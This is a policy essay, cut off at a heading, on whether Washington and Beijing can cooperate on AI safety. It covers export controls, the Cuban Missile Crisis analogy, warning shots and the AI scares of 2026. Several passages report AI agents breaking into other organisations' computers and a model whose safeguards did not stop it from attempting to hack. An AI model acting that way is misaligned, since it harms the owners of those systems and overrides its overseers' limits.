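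McGuire's estimate of 18 to 24 months has less support, and he does not show how he reached it. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow closely behind American ones, for instance by copying their outputs and adopting methods they had already proven. McGuire might answer that a complete cutoff of American chips would widen the gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

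Losing both sources would hurt, but a lead in computing power does not turn into an equal lead in ability. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and is still only about six and a half months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. (That ratio is less extreme than McGuire's 2 percent because it counts the computing power each country has, and McGuire counts what China makes in a year.)

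A larger lead might not make Washington any readier to accept limits. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports hearing repeatedly in Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough and got no clear answer. McGuire's plan needs the stronger country to restrain itself at some point, but in September Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to open up to China.

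The United States may also not need to bargain with Beijing before slowing down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy. The ChinaTalk article concludes that Washington could regulate its own companies without an agreement and probably keep its lead. This weakens the case for pressuring China as a route to safety, although it relies on the same Chinese dependence as McGuire's argument about leverage.

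### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie, 2026), Singer says that Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. The exchange would be lopsided because chips keep working for years after delivery, while China could quietly drop a promise to test its models carefully and Americans would struggle to find out.

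Singer still wants narrow talks about the most extreme risks, because Chinese researchers now take them more seriously than they did at the time of the Geneva talks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer would have the two sides discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data, or specialist knowledge from fields such as biology. AI companies would advise the American side on what it could safely disclose.

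Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS also suggested handling chips in separate meetings, which he told TAG24 might improve the atmosphere. Beijing could still ask for chips in those meetings under Sun's proposal, whereas Singer opposes trading chips for safety in any meeting.

The two governments have hardly separated AI safety and export controls in practice. They held their first AI dialogue of 2026 inside their trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue there, according to Global Times. American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up". The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule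 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By that account, Bessent's Chinese counterparts have to discuss safety with the head of a department that helped direct the restrictions.

Washington has also bargained over export controls before, though for access to minerals rather than for safety. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, which China's commerce ministry called "extremely malicious" (Liu 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and the two governments then shelved both measures as part of a truce (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get controls lifted by threatening to withhold minerals but not by promising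 safety.

### The Chinese case against controls

Chinese officials object to the controls as an attack on their country's development. On 17 November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of having "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security", according to The Business Times. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told the same newspaper that the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except possibly Taiwan.

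This resentment matters for safety because AI chips have so many uses. A government that tries to keep its rival behind in medicine, industry and war will struggle to convince it that a proposed limit on AI is only about safety. McGuire, for example, wants to widen the gap first and negotiate later, when China would have "little leverage". A Chinese official who read this would have reason to suspect that any American safety proposal was the second stage of a plan to hold China back.

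American policy has also been hard to read. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 fairly advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That same year Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling at least three times, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

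Export controls could also weaken the leverage they are meant to create. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that Beijing's priority is to stop depending on American technology within two or three years. DeepSeek is already moving towards chips made by China's Huawei. If China succeeds, American controls will lose much of their force, perhaps before Washington has decided what it wants in return for lifting them.

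But lifting the controls would not be enough to create trust. China refused American calls in 1999 and 2001, long before the chip dispute, and its suspicion of arms control goes back further. Some cooperation also does not require trust, as Sun told Lim and Kok about the incident channel. The Chinese argument is therefore stronger against binding limits, which require each side to believe the other is not seeking an advantage.

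### Whether Beijing would exploit an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against even seeking such limits. They say Beijing would welcome an AI treaty for two reasons. American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States while China kept working. They want Washington to deny China the technology unilaterally, without aiming for an eventual agreement.

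There is some evidence of Chinese bad faith. In July 2025 China's premier proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The campaign is good evidence that China will use AI against other countries. It is weaker evidence that China would break a particular promise, since Washington and Moscow also spied on each other while they negotiated arms treaties.

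Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty's limits on its armed forces. They acknowledge that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Better inspections would not have helped, so the case illustrates a problem with enforcement more than with detection.

In September, China supported a G20 text that discouraged new AI rules, which does not fit well with the idea that Beijing wants to slow the United States, the leader in AI. Chinese state-backed media also attacked American executives who called for slower development, whom Beijing might have encouraged if it wanted a US slowdown. Beijing may have feared that any slowdown would spread to China.

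McGuire says Beijing dislikes arms control, while Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly favors it. Both could be right if Beijing wants limits on other countries but not on itself, as many governments do. The obvious answer is an equal limit on both countries that each can check. Dodge and Hochberg think such checks are almost impossible for AI, though large groups of chips, at least, are hard to hide.

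Their objection is weaker against talks that produce no commitments, since neither side would have anything to violate. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would learn about the United States too, so the benefit depends on how well each delegation prepares.

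Denying chips to China also does nothing about dangerous Chinese models that already exist. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack, and Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. The US government can reduce that danger at home by improving its defences, but only Chinese companies or their government can decide what those companies release next.

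### Two disputes and two summits

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies sent millions of requests to American models, partly through intermediaries that hid who was sending them, and trained their own models on the answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew.

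A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the charge as a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, which cannot be right, because Epoch AI's records give the model's release date as 29 September 2025. The error makes the American case look careless, but it does not clear DeepSeek or the other five companies.

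The two governments nevertheless held their AI talks in New York 12 days after the accusation. Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to establish the regular dialogue and the incident channel.

The November rule was a more serious blow because it affected China's supply of computing power. Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that would give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. They also need one to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Chinese companies may still rent computing power from data centres inside the United States.

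Reuters' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders. Lutnick's delays and a scandal that month over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China may also have influenced the rule's timing. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen two days after the rule appeared. China's account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

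On 24 November China also extended until 27 January its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The materials go into chips and military equipment, and letting the ban resume three days later, as scheduled, would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but could still escalate if Washington went further.

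Serious quarrels over AI therefore do not always stop the two governments from talking about it. The AI talks have so far survived disputes better than the nuclear talks, which China suspended in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But the evidence from November is weaker than the evidence from September, because only the presidents are known to have discussed AI in November, and the session for specialists may not have taken place. Guo Shan thought the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks.

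Both governments also had other reasons to protect the summits. Trump wanted China to buy American farm goods, and Xi wanted to prevent further chip controls. If the talks had been only about AI, the same quarrels might have ended them. Washington also showed some restraint. The September advisory imposed no penalties, and Trump put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen.

None of this tests McGuire's plan. The US was not applying maximum pressure, since it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for companies with Chinese ties, and a few weeks of tighter rules are too short a time to change Beijing's view of arms control. The two summits also didn't test whether China would accept or keep a binding limit, because neither government is known to have proposed one. China's willingness to keep talking fits equally well with a sincere interest in safety and with McGuire's suspicion that it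 is after technology.

The talks may soon come under more strain. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. The Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls. The tariff truce also expires on 10 January.

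## The argument that cooperation needs a crisis first

In proposing to put pressure on China, McGuire assumes that Chinese leaders will not currently accept limits on AI. He thinks an outside shock, an AI "Cuban Missile Crisis", might change their minds, although he would rather not wait for one. Others doubt that any government will take difficult steps on AI until it has been badly frightened. The argument that a crisis must come first relies heavily on one example, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. By the following August, they had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty restricting nuclear tests.

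### Talks, a working channel or binding limits

Washington and Beijing have already started talking, so hardly anyone still says they need a crisis to start. McGuire thinks a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, even though it would not change Beijing's outlook. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that official engagement cannot wait, even if it is modest at first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) give the same advice in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

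A second version of the argument is that the two governments will not build a working channel without a crisis. The industry analyst Paul Triolo disagrees. MacCarthy and Schonander, who are more doubtful, report that he thinks the official dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism". Trump and Xi have since agreed to establish the AI incident channel but have not finished it, so someone who accepts the argument could still say that only an emergency will make the channel work. However, Beijing ignored American calls during emergencies in 1999, 2001 and 2022.

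McGuire is mainly concerned with binding limits. He thinks a crisis might make China accept them, but that pressure could do so without one. Bremmer, in *How the World Must Respond to the AI Revolution*, comes closer to arguing that cooperation needs a crisis first. He predicts that policymakers are unlikely to take expensive and complicated steps until they face real crises caused by AI. Yet he also says that the United States and China "can't wait" for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis.

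Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, sees leverage as the way to get a deal with China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he says the Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage in 2024. He wanted the two sides to use the May 2026 summit to acknowledge shared AI risk in one sentence and each name an official to work on it. He would keep competing hard on everything else.

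The crisis argument is mostly a forecast, then, since none of these writers recommends waiting for a disaster. As a forecast about binding limits, it rests on four premises:

1. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before October 1962.
2. The crisis caused the two agreements of 1963.
3. Chinese leaders have no comparable memory, so they do not feel the danger.
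4. AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the lesson to carry over.

### What the superpowers had agreed before Cuba

McGuire's claim that the nuclear negotiations had "zero substantive results" before the crisis is too strong. On 1 December 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. It also lets them inspect one another's stations there at any time, which the Soviet Union would not allow at home for fear of spies. The governments were building on a year and a half of scientific cooperation and had not had a scare over Antarctica. But neither superpower had weapons there, so they gave up very little.

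The testing moratorium is a better counterexample because it affected weapons that both countries were still developing. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went nearly three years without a full-scale nuclear test, starting in the autumn of 1958. President Eisenhower had qualms about the arms race, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. The three governments had no treaty and no agreed way of checking compliance. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and in 1962 the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions. McGuire could fairly reply that the superpowers failed to make their restraint last.

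Both 1963 agreements also had a long history. The chronology below draws on Kimball and Boese and on two State Department histories from Atomic Archive, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* and *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

| Date | Nuclear testing | Communication between leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | Fallout from an American test sickens the crew of a Japanese fishing boat; Moscow proposes a test ban within a larger disarmament plan | Moscow proposes safeguards against surprise attack |
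| 1958 | The moratorium begins and test ban talks open | Experts on surprise attack meet in Geneva without result |
| May 1960 | The talks collapse after Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane | |
| September 1961 | Moscow resumes testing and rejects a Western offer to ban tests in the atmosphere | Kennedy proposes an international study of risks such as "failure of communication" |
| April–July 1962 | Washington resumes tests in the atmosphere | Washington, then Moscow, proposes better communication between heads of government |
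| August 1962 | Washington and London offer a ban in the atmosphere, under water and in space | |
| **October 1962** | **Cuban Missile Crisis** | **Cuban Missile Crisis** |
| December 1962 | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offers a few inspections | Washington proposes a direct link that the two sides could adopt separately |
| June 1963 | Kennedy announces test ban talks in Moscow | The two governments sign the Hotline Agreement |
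| July–August 1963 | Khrushchev accepts a limited ban; the three powers sign it | |

### What the crisis changed

By July 1962 both superpowers had proposed better communication between heads of government, but only as part of plans for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. That December, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington listed a communications link among several measures that the two sides could adopt together or separately. They signed an agreement on the link six months later. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, calls the crisis the "final, compelling impetus" for an idea that dated from 1954. The crisis seems to have led the two governments to agree on one small, useful measure without settling everything else first.

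The test ban is a harder case. In August 1962 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Moscow a ban, without inspections, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, according to *Nuclear Tests*, a news report from that week on Papers Past. A year later the three governments signed a treaty covering the same three places. Khrushchev did not accept the idea until July 1963, so something had changed his mind.

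The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy and Khrushchev both realised how close they had come to nuclear war and tried to reduce tensions. Khrushchev's offer in December 1962 to allow inspections is good evidence of this. But the two sides then argued for months over the number of inspections, and by July Khrushchev would not accept even one and dismissed American promises not to spy.

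Other pressures pushed the governments towards a limited ban. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, in a history of arms control quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about the environmental damage from testing. The Soviet Union was also falling out with China, and delegations from the two countries were quarrelling in Moscow in the same weeks as the test ban talks. Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, reports that scholars have generally treated the treaty as part of an American effort to widen that split. Wang thinks Kennedy was more interested in exploiting the split than in widening it.

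The Cuban missile crisis probably explains the timing of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty better than its contents. The negotiators needed only ten days that July because eight years of argument had already narrowed their differences. Without the crisis, they might have reached the same treaty later or not at all.

The treaty was also a mild limit. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them extensive underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow weapons development, and that it weakened public pressure for a full ban. The superpowers did not limit their missiles and missile defences until 1972. This is why McGuire, who counts the hotline and a ban on the most visible tests, can write that agreements came nine months after the crisis, while Beall writes that nuclear coordination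 took more than a decade. Beall's figure is the relevant one for anyone hoping that a shock would make two rivals restrain their most important technology.

### What Chinese leaders remember

Former Biden officials told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that China had no "muscle memory" of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In an interview with The Wire China, he summarises their view that Chinese people associate technology with success and catastrophe with politics, such as the Cultural Revolution. McGuire similarly says that China has never been through anything like the missile crisis.

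China came close to war with the Soviet Union in 1969. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but the operator in Beijing refused to connect him. Over the summer Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. Kosygin and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport in September. Border talks opened in October, but most of China's leaders left Beijing that month because they feared a Soviet attack.

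The crisis led to talks but not to limits on nuclear weapons, and China and the Soviet Union did not agree on most of their eastern border until 1991. The crisis also frightened China's leaders, who built shelters and sought better relations with the United States, which feared Moscow too.

The collision near Hainan in April 2001 was much less dangerous, but it involved the United States. A Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans from the spy plane for 11 days. The two militaries already had a forum for discussing safety at sea and in the air, but they did not agree on detailed rules for encounters between aircraft until 2015, 14 years after the collision.

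Chinese strategists draw a different lesson from the Cold War. When Beall mentioned to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that nuclear coordination had grown slowly after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. People who think this way might conclude from an AI crisis that being behind is dangerous, and become more determined to catch up.

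Mallaby doubts that the Chinese need a disaster to take AI risks seriously. On an eight-day visit in 2026 he had about 30 conversations about AI, and people kept raising safety before he did. His Chinese translator warned him that this was a conversation among elites and that the Communist Party mainly wanted to accelerate. Mallaby admits that he did not survey all of China's decision-makers. His trip is reasonable evidence of what researchers and company staff think but weak evidence about the leadership, which would have to agree to any limit.

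### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, an expert on treaties, told Mallaby that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI. A bomb looks different from a power station, so negotiators can say what they are banning. But the same AI system may do both harmless and harmful work.

The difference would matter during a crisis as well as afterwards. In 1962 American aircraft photographed the missile sites, everyone knew who had built them, and American forces could watch Soviet ships carry the missiles away. If American officials learned that an AI system in a Chinese laboratory had begun to improve itself rapidly, Xi might agree to stop the work, but they would have no comparable way to see that it had stopped.

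The peaceful ending in 1962 was also far from certain. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the missile sites, according to a Brookings commentary on AI and nuclear war. Soviet submarine commanders nearby had nuclear torpedoes and might have used them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a private deal involving American missiles in Turkey. Relying on a similar crisis to bring about cooperation on AI carries the risk that a president would follow advice to attack.

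The two countries might keep racing even after a disaster that frightened everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of rivals competing to build artificial general intelligence, in which each compares the result of going first with the result of letting the other go first. A catastrophe would harm both rivals, whoever caused it, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, makes both expect a catastrophe to do more harm, but this alone gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

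A warning shot could even speed up the race. Suppose each government believes that its own AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, each expects a loss of 10 units if it goes first and 20 if its rival does, a difference of 10. If a warning shot persuades both that the damage would be 1,000 units, the difference grows to 100. Each then has a stronger reason to hurry, because each thinks it is the more careful one.

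The cancellation depends on the governments having only two options, going first or going second. If each could stop and check that the other had stopped, the prospect of a worse catastrophe would give them more reason to stop. In the model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. The result would then depend heavily on what plans for liability or verification exist before the disaster.

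### Crises that led nowhere

People who begin with a treaty and look backwards for a scare will usually find one, because the Cold War had so many. To find out whether crises cause agreements, they would also have to look at crises that led to none and at agreements that followed no crisis. A few of the relevant cases are:

| | Agreement within about a year | No comparable agreement within about a year |
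|---|---|---|
| **After a crisis or serious accident** | Cuba, 1962; the Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | U-2 shootdown, 1960; Hainan collision, 2001; Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 |
| **Without one** | Antarctic Treaty, 1959; ABM Treaty, 1972; US-Chinese statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Test ban talks, spring 1961; US-Chinese AI talks, 2024–25 |

The cases in the bottom left show that a crisis is not always necessary for an agreement, and those in the top right show that it is not always enough. The top-left cases alone show neither point. The table cannot show how much a crisis raises the odds of an agreement, which would require a full list of crises and agreements and a rule for what counts as each.

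A defender of the crisis argument could dispute some of the cases in the bottom left. The leaders who signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and fear from it may still have influenced them. McGuire accepts that the 2024 statement was sensible but calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability that both governments would willingly keep AI out of. These points are fair, but they narrow the argument to limits that require a government to give up something it wants, and the superpowers got no further than a partial test ban in the year after the Cuban crisis.

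Some of the most dangerous moments led to no cooperation because few people knew about them. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged correctly that it was false. The public did not hear of it for years. That November Soviet commanders prepared real nuclear weapons because they feared a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. In the same month Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe to protest new American deployments. The superpowers signed a treaty on those missiles in 1987, but only after a new leader had taken power in Moscow.

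China has often responded to a crisis by suspending talks. After the US bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing suspended military contacts and arms control consultations with Washington. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation in five other areas, among them climate change and drug trafficking. The two governments agreed to resume military talks in November 2023, 15 months later. In July 2024 Beijing suspended a new round of arms control talks after a single meeting, again over Taiwan.

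Washington has done the same. The Pentagon cut back its contacts with the Chinese military after the 2001 collision.

Even a crisis that threatens both countries may not lead them to cooperate. A quarrel over Taiwan gives each government someone to blame, whereas a runaway AI system might threaten both equally, so these crises are arguably a poor guide to how the two would respond to one. But the Covid pandemic threatened both countries, and their governments spent much of it arguing about where the virus had come from. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and the United States did not take part.

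### A short opening for prepared proposals

A better version of the argument is that a crisis gives governments a brief opportunity to act, but only on proposals that already exist. The political scientist John Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window. In his account, major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. A disaster can make people recognise the problem overnight, but experts may need years to work out the solution.

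The hotline and the test ban of 1963 fit this version well, since both followed drafts from before the crisis. Chernobyl fits too. Within five months of the accident in April 1986, governments adopted one convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents and another on helping each other deal with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union had joined before the accident, already had guidelines on the subject and lawyers who could draft treaties. The fallout had also crossed borders, and scientists could trace it to one reactor. Governments adopted no comparable treaties after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, though both led to changes in safety practice.

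Preparation alone isn't enough either. Negotiators had worked on a complete test ban for years before 1963, and even the Cuban missile crisis did not bring one about. When the American delegation reached Moscow that July, its members telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew who understood how to detect underground explosions, but none called back. The two leaders chose a partial ban that needed no inspectors and let their laboratories keep testing underground. After an AI disaster, the US and Chinese governments might likewise choose whatever was easiest to accept, such as a better hotline, without restricting the training of dangerous models.

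The two governments might also adopt proposals aimed at each other. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting the development of more powerful general AI, notes that after a crisis, governments often adopt policies that are ready and look easy. Congress can pass a ban on selling chips to China more easily than two governments can negotiate an inspection agreement. Supporters of new restrictions will probably have proposals ready even if supporters of cooperation do not.

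Scher and colleagues say that an agreement to halt work on superintelligence should be ready to implement once the political will exists, and they have written the text. But the two governments still have no agreed definition of an AI incident, no shared test and no inspectors who have practised on a real data centre. They can only fill these gaps by working together before a crisis, so even someone who expects a crisis to be decisive has a reason to want routine technical meetings now.

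Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think an opportunity for cooperation already exists and could pass without any crisis. They want Washington to act before Beijing fully mobilises its industry behind AI, because a government that has made that effort will be less willing to stop. They also say Washington should reassure Beijing that it will not use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. McGuire would do nearly the reverse and make Beijing more worried about American AI. This might frighten China into bargaining, but it might also cause the mobilisation that Brundage and Werner fear.

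### What waiting could cost

An AI disaster might not leave time for another attempt at an agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders still controlled their weapons and could return to their draft agreements. No agreement could undo the spread of a dangerous model to computers in many countries, or of a pathogen designed with its help. McGuire calls waiting a gamble on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus". The world might not recover from a disaster that severe, and a smaller one might change nothing.

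Waiting for a crisis could also make an agreement harder, or even impossible, to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that superintelligence may arrive soon and that some advances in AI would rule out reliable monitoring. For example, if developers learned to train powerful models on a few hundred chips, inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres.

People might not recognise the event as an AI disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic caused with the help of AI. Scientists still have not settled the origin of Covid, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The company that ran the model could search its records, but it might have deleted them or prefer to hide them. The culprit might also have spread the work over several accounts. Governments might then use more AI to improve their defences against disease,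 without changing the models.

According to the essay, investigators could often tell that attackers had used AI against power, water or fuel supplies, but governments might conclude that they needed more AI for defence. If a foreign rival had carried out the attack during a larger conflict, people would blame the rival and pay little attention to the technology.

Misplaced blame could be the most dangerous outcome for the United States and China. In an interview with the journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Xiao called the prospect of mistaking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack "really terrifying". Such a mistake would push the two governments towards retaliation just when, according to the crisis argument, they would cooperate.

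### Experiments with imagined crises

If a real crisis is too dangerous to wait for, imagining one might have some of the same benefits. Military planners use war games for this reason. Three small experiments have tested whether thinking about an AI crisis makes ordinary people more supportive of cooperation or more hopeful about it.

In the first study, described in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a chat group for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic, estimated the chances of four kinds of US-Chinese cooperation in the next 100 years. Before estimating, about half of them read a story in which they were the US president. In the story, their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, and unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of this group,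 38 percent ordered the strike.

They also gave higher estimates for all four kinds of cooperation. Their average for an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons was 48 percent, against 39 percent in the other group. For a joint pause in AI development, it was 19 percent against 13. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that differences this large would appear about one time in 25 if the story had no effect. However, people were estimating how likely cooperation was, not saying whether they wanted it. Someone who read the story might have concluded that a terrible crisis was likely and that the governments would cooperate after it.

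Two later experiments measured support for international cooperation among Americans, including liberals and conservatives. In one, 39 people worked through a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most decided they would trust nobody. In the other, 40 people played the president in a crisis much like the one in the first experiment and had to decide whether to attack China. Neither exercise significantly changed support for cooperation.

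These results are weak evidence about whether an imagined crisis can change minds, because the samples were so small. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the groups' averages differ by about 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If the standard deviation on a seven-point scale were about one point, the exercise would have to raise support by about 0.9 points for the effect to have that chance of being detected.

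The participants had almost no room to move that far. Before the exercises could have any effect, they agreed strongly that no single country should control superintelligent AI, averaging above 6 out of 7. Their preference for a joint international project over a race scored 5.6 to 6.1. Such statements are easy to agree with when nothing is at stake, so the high scores may show politeness towards the idea of cooperation more than a willingness to give anything up for it.

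In the crisis experiment, 90 percent of the conservatives and 20 percent of the liberals ordered the strike, yet the two groups supported cooperation about equally. The sample was too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Many participants evidently saw no contradiction between favouring a joint project with China and bombing it in an emergency. No one has run the experiment on presidents or party leaders, who have more information and more to lose than survey volunteers.

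## What the near misses of 2026 did to the talks

The two governments had three AI scares to react to in 2026. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding flaws in software. In the spring a false intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. From July, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI and in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Only the Mythos decision was public before the May summit, which weakens the case that the scares caused the agreements.

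The ship incident is the only near miss in the strict sense, an event that could have caused grave harm if nobody had stopped it. Mythos was a warning about what a model could do, and the break-ins had already done a little harm.

### Who knew what, and when

The table lists the date of each event separately from the dates when governments and the public learned of it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates for the Australian break-in, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives those for the company's own cases.

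| Event | When it happened | When governments knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finds that Mythos is unusually good at hacking | By April 2026 | April at the latest | April |
| False US intelligence report about a Chinese ship | Spring, during the war with Iran; exact date not public | The US military knew at the time; there is no sign that Beijing did | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into another company's systems | By July | Not public | By 23 July |
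| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | June | Australia learned of it in September | September |
| Anthropic's models break into outside systems in four cases | By early September | Not public | 30 July to 9 September |

The talks followed a schedule independent of the near misses. On 24 April a US Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, and the presidents met there on 13–15 May. Officials were planning September talks by 21 July and held them in New York on 20 September. The two leaders agreed on the channel later that week.

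### Mythos and the May agreement

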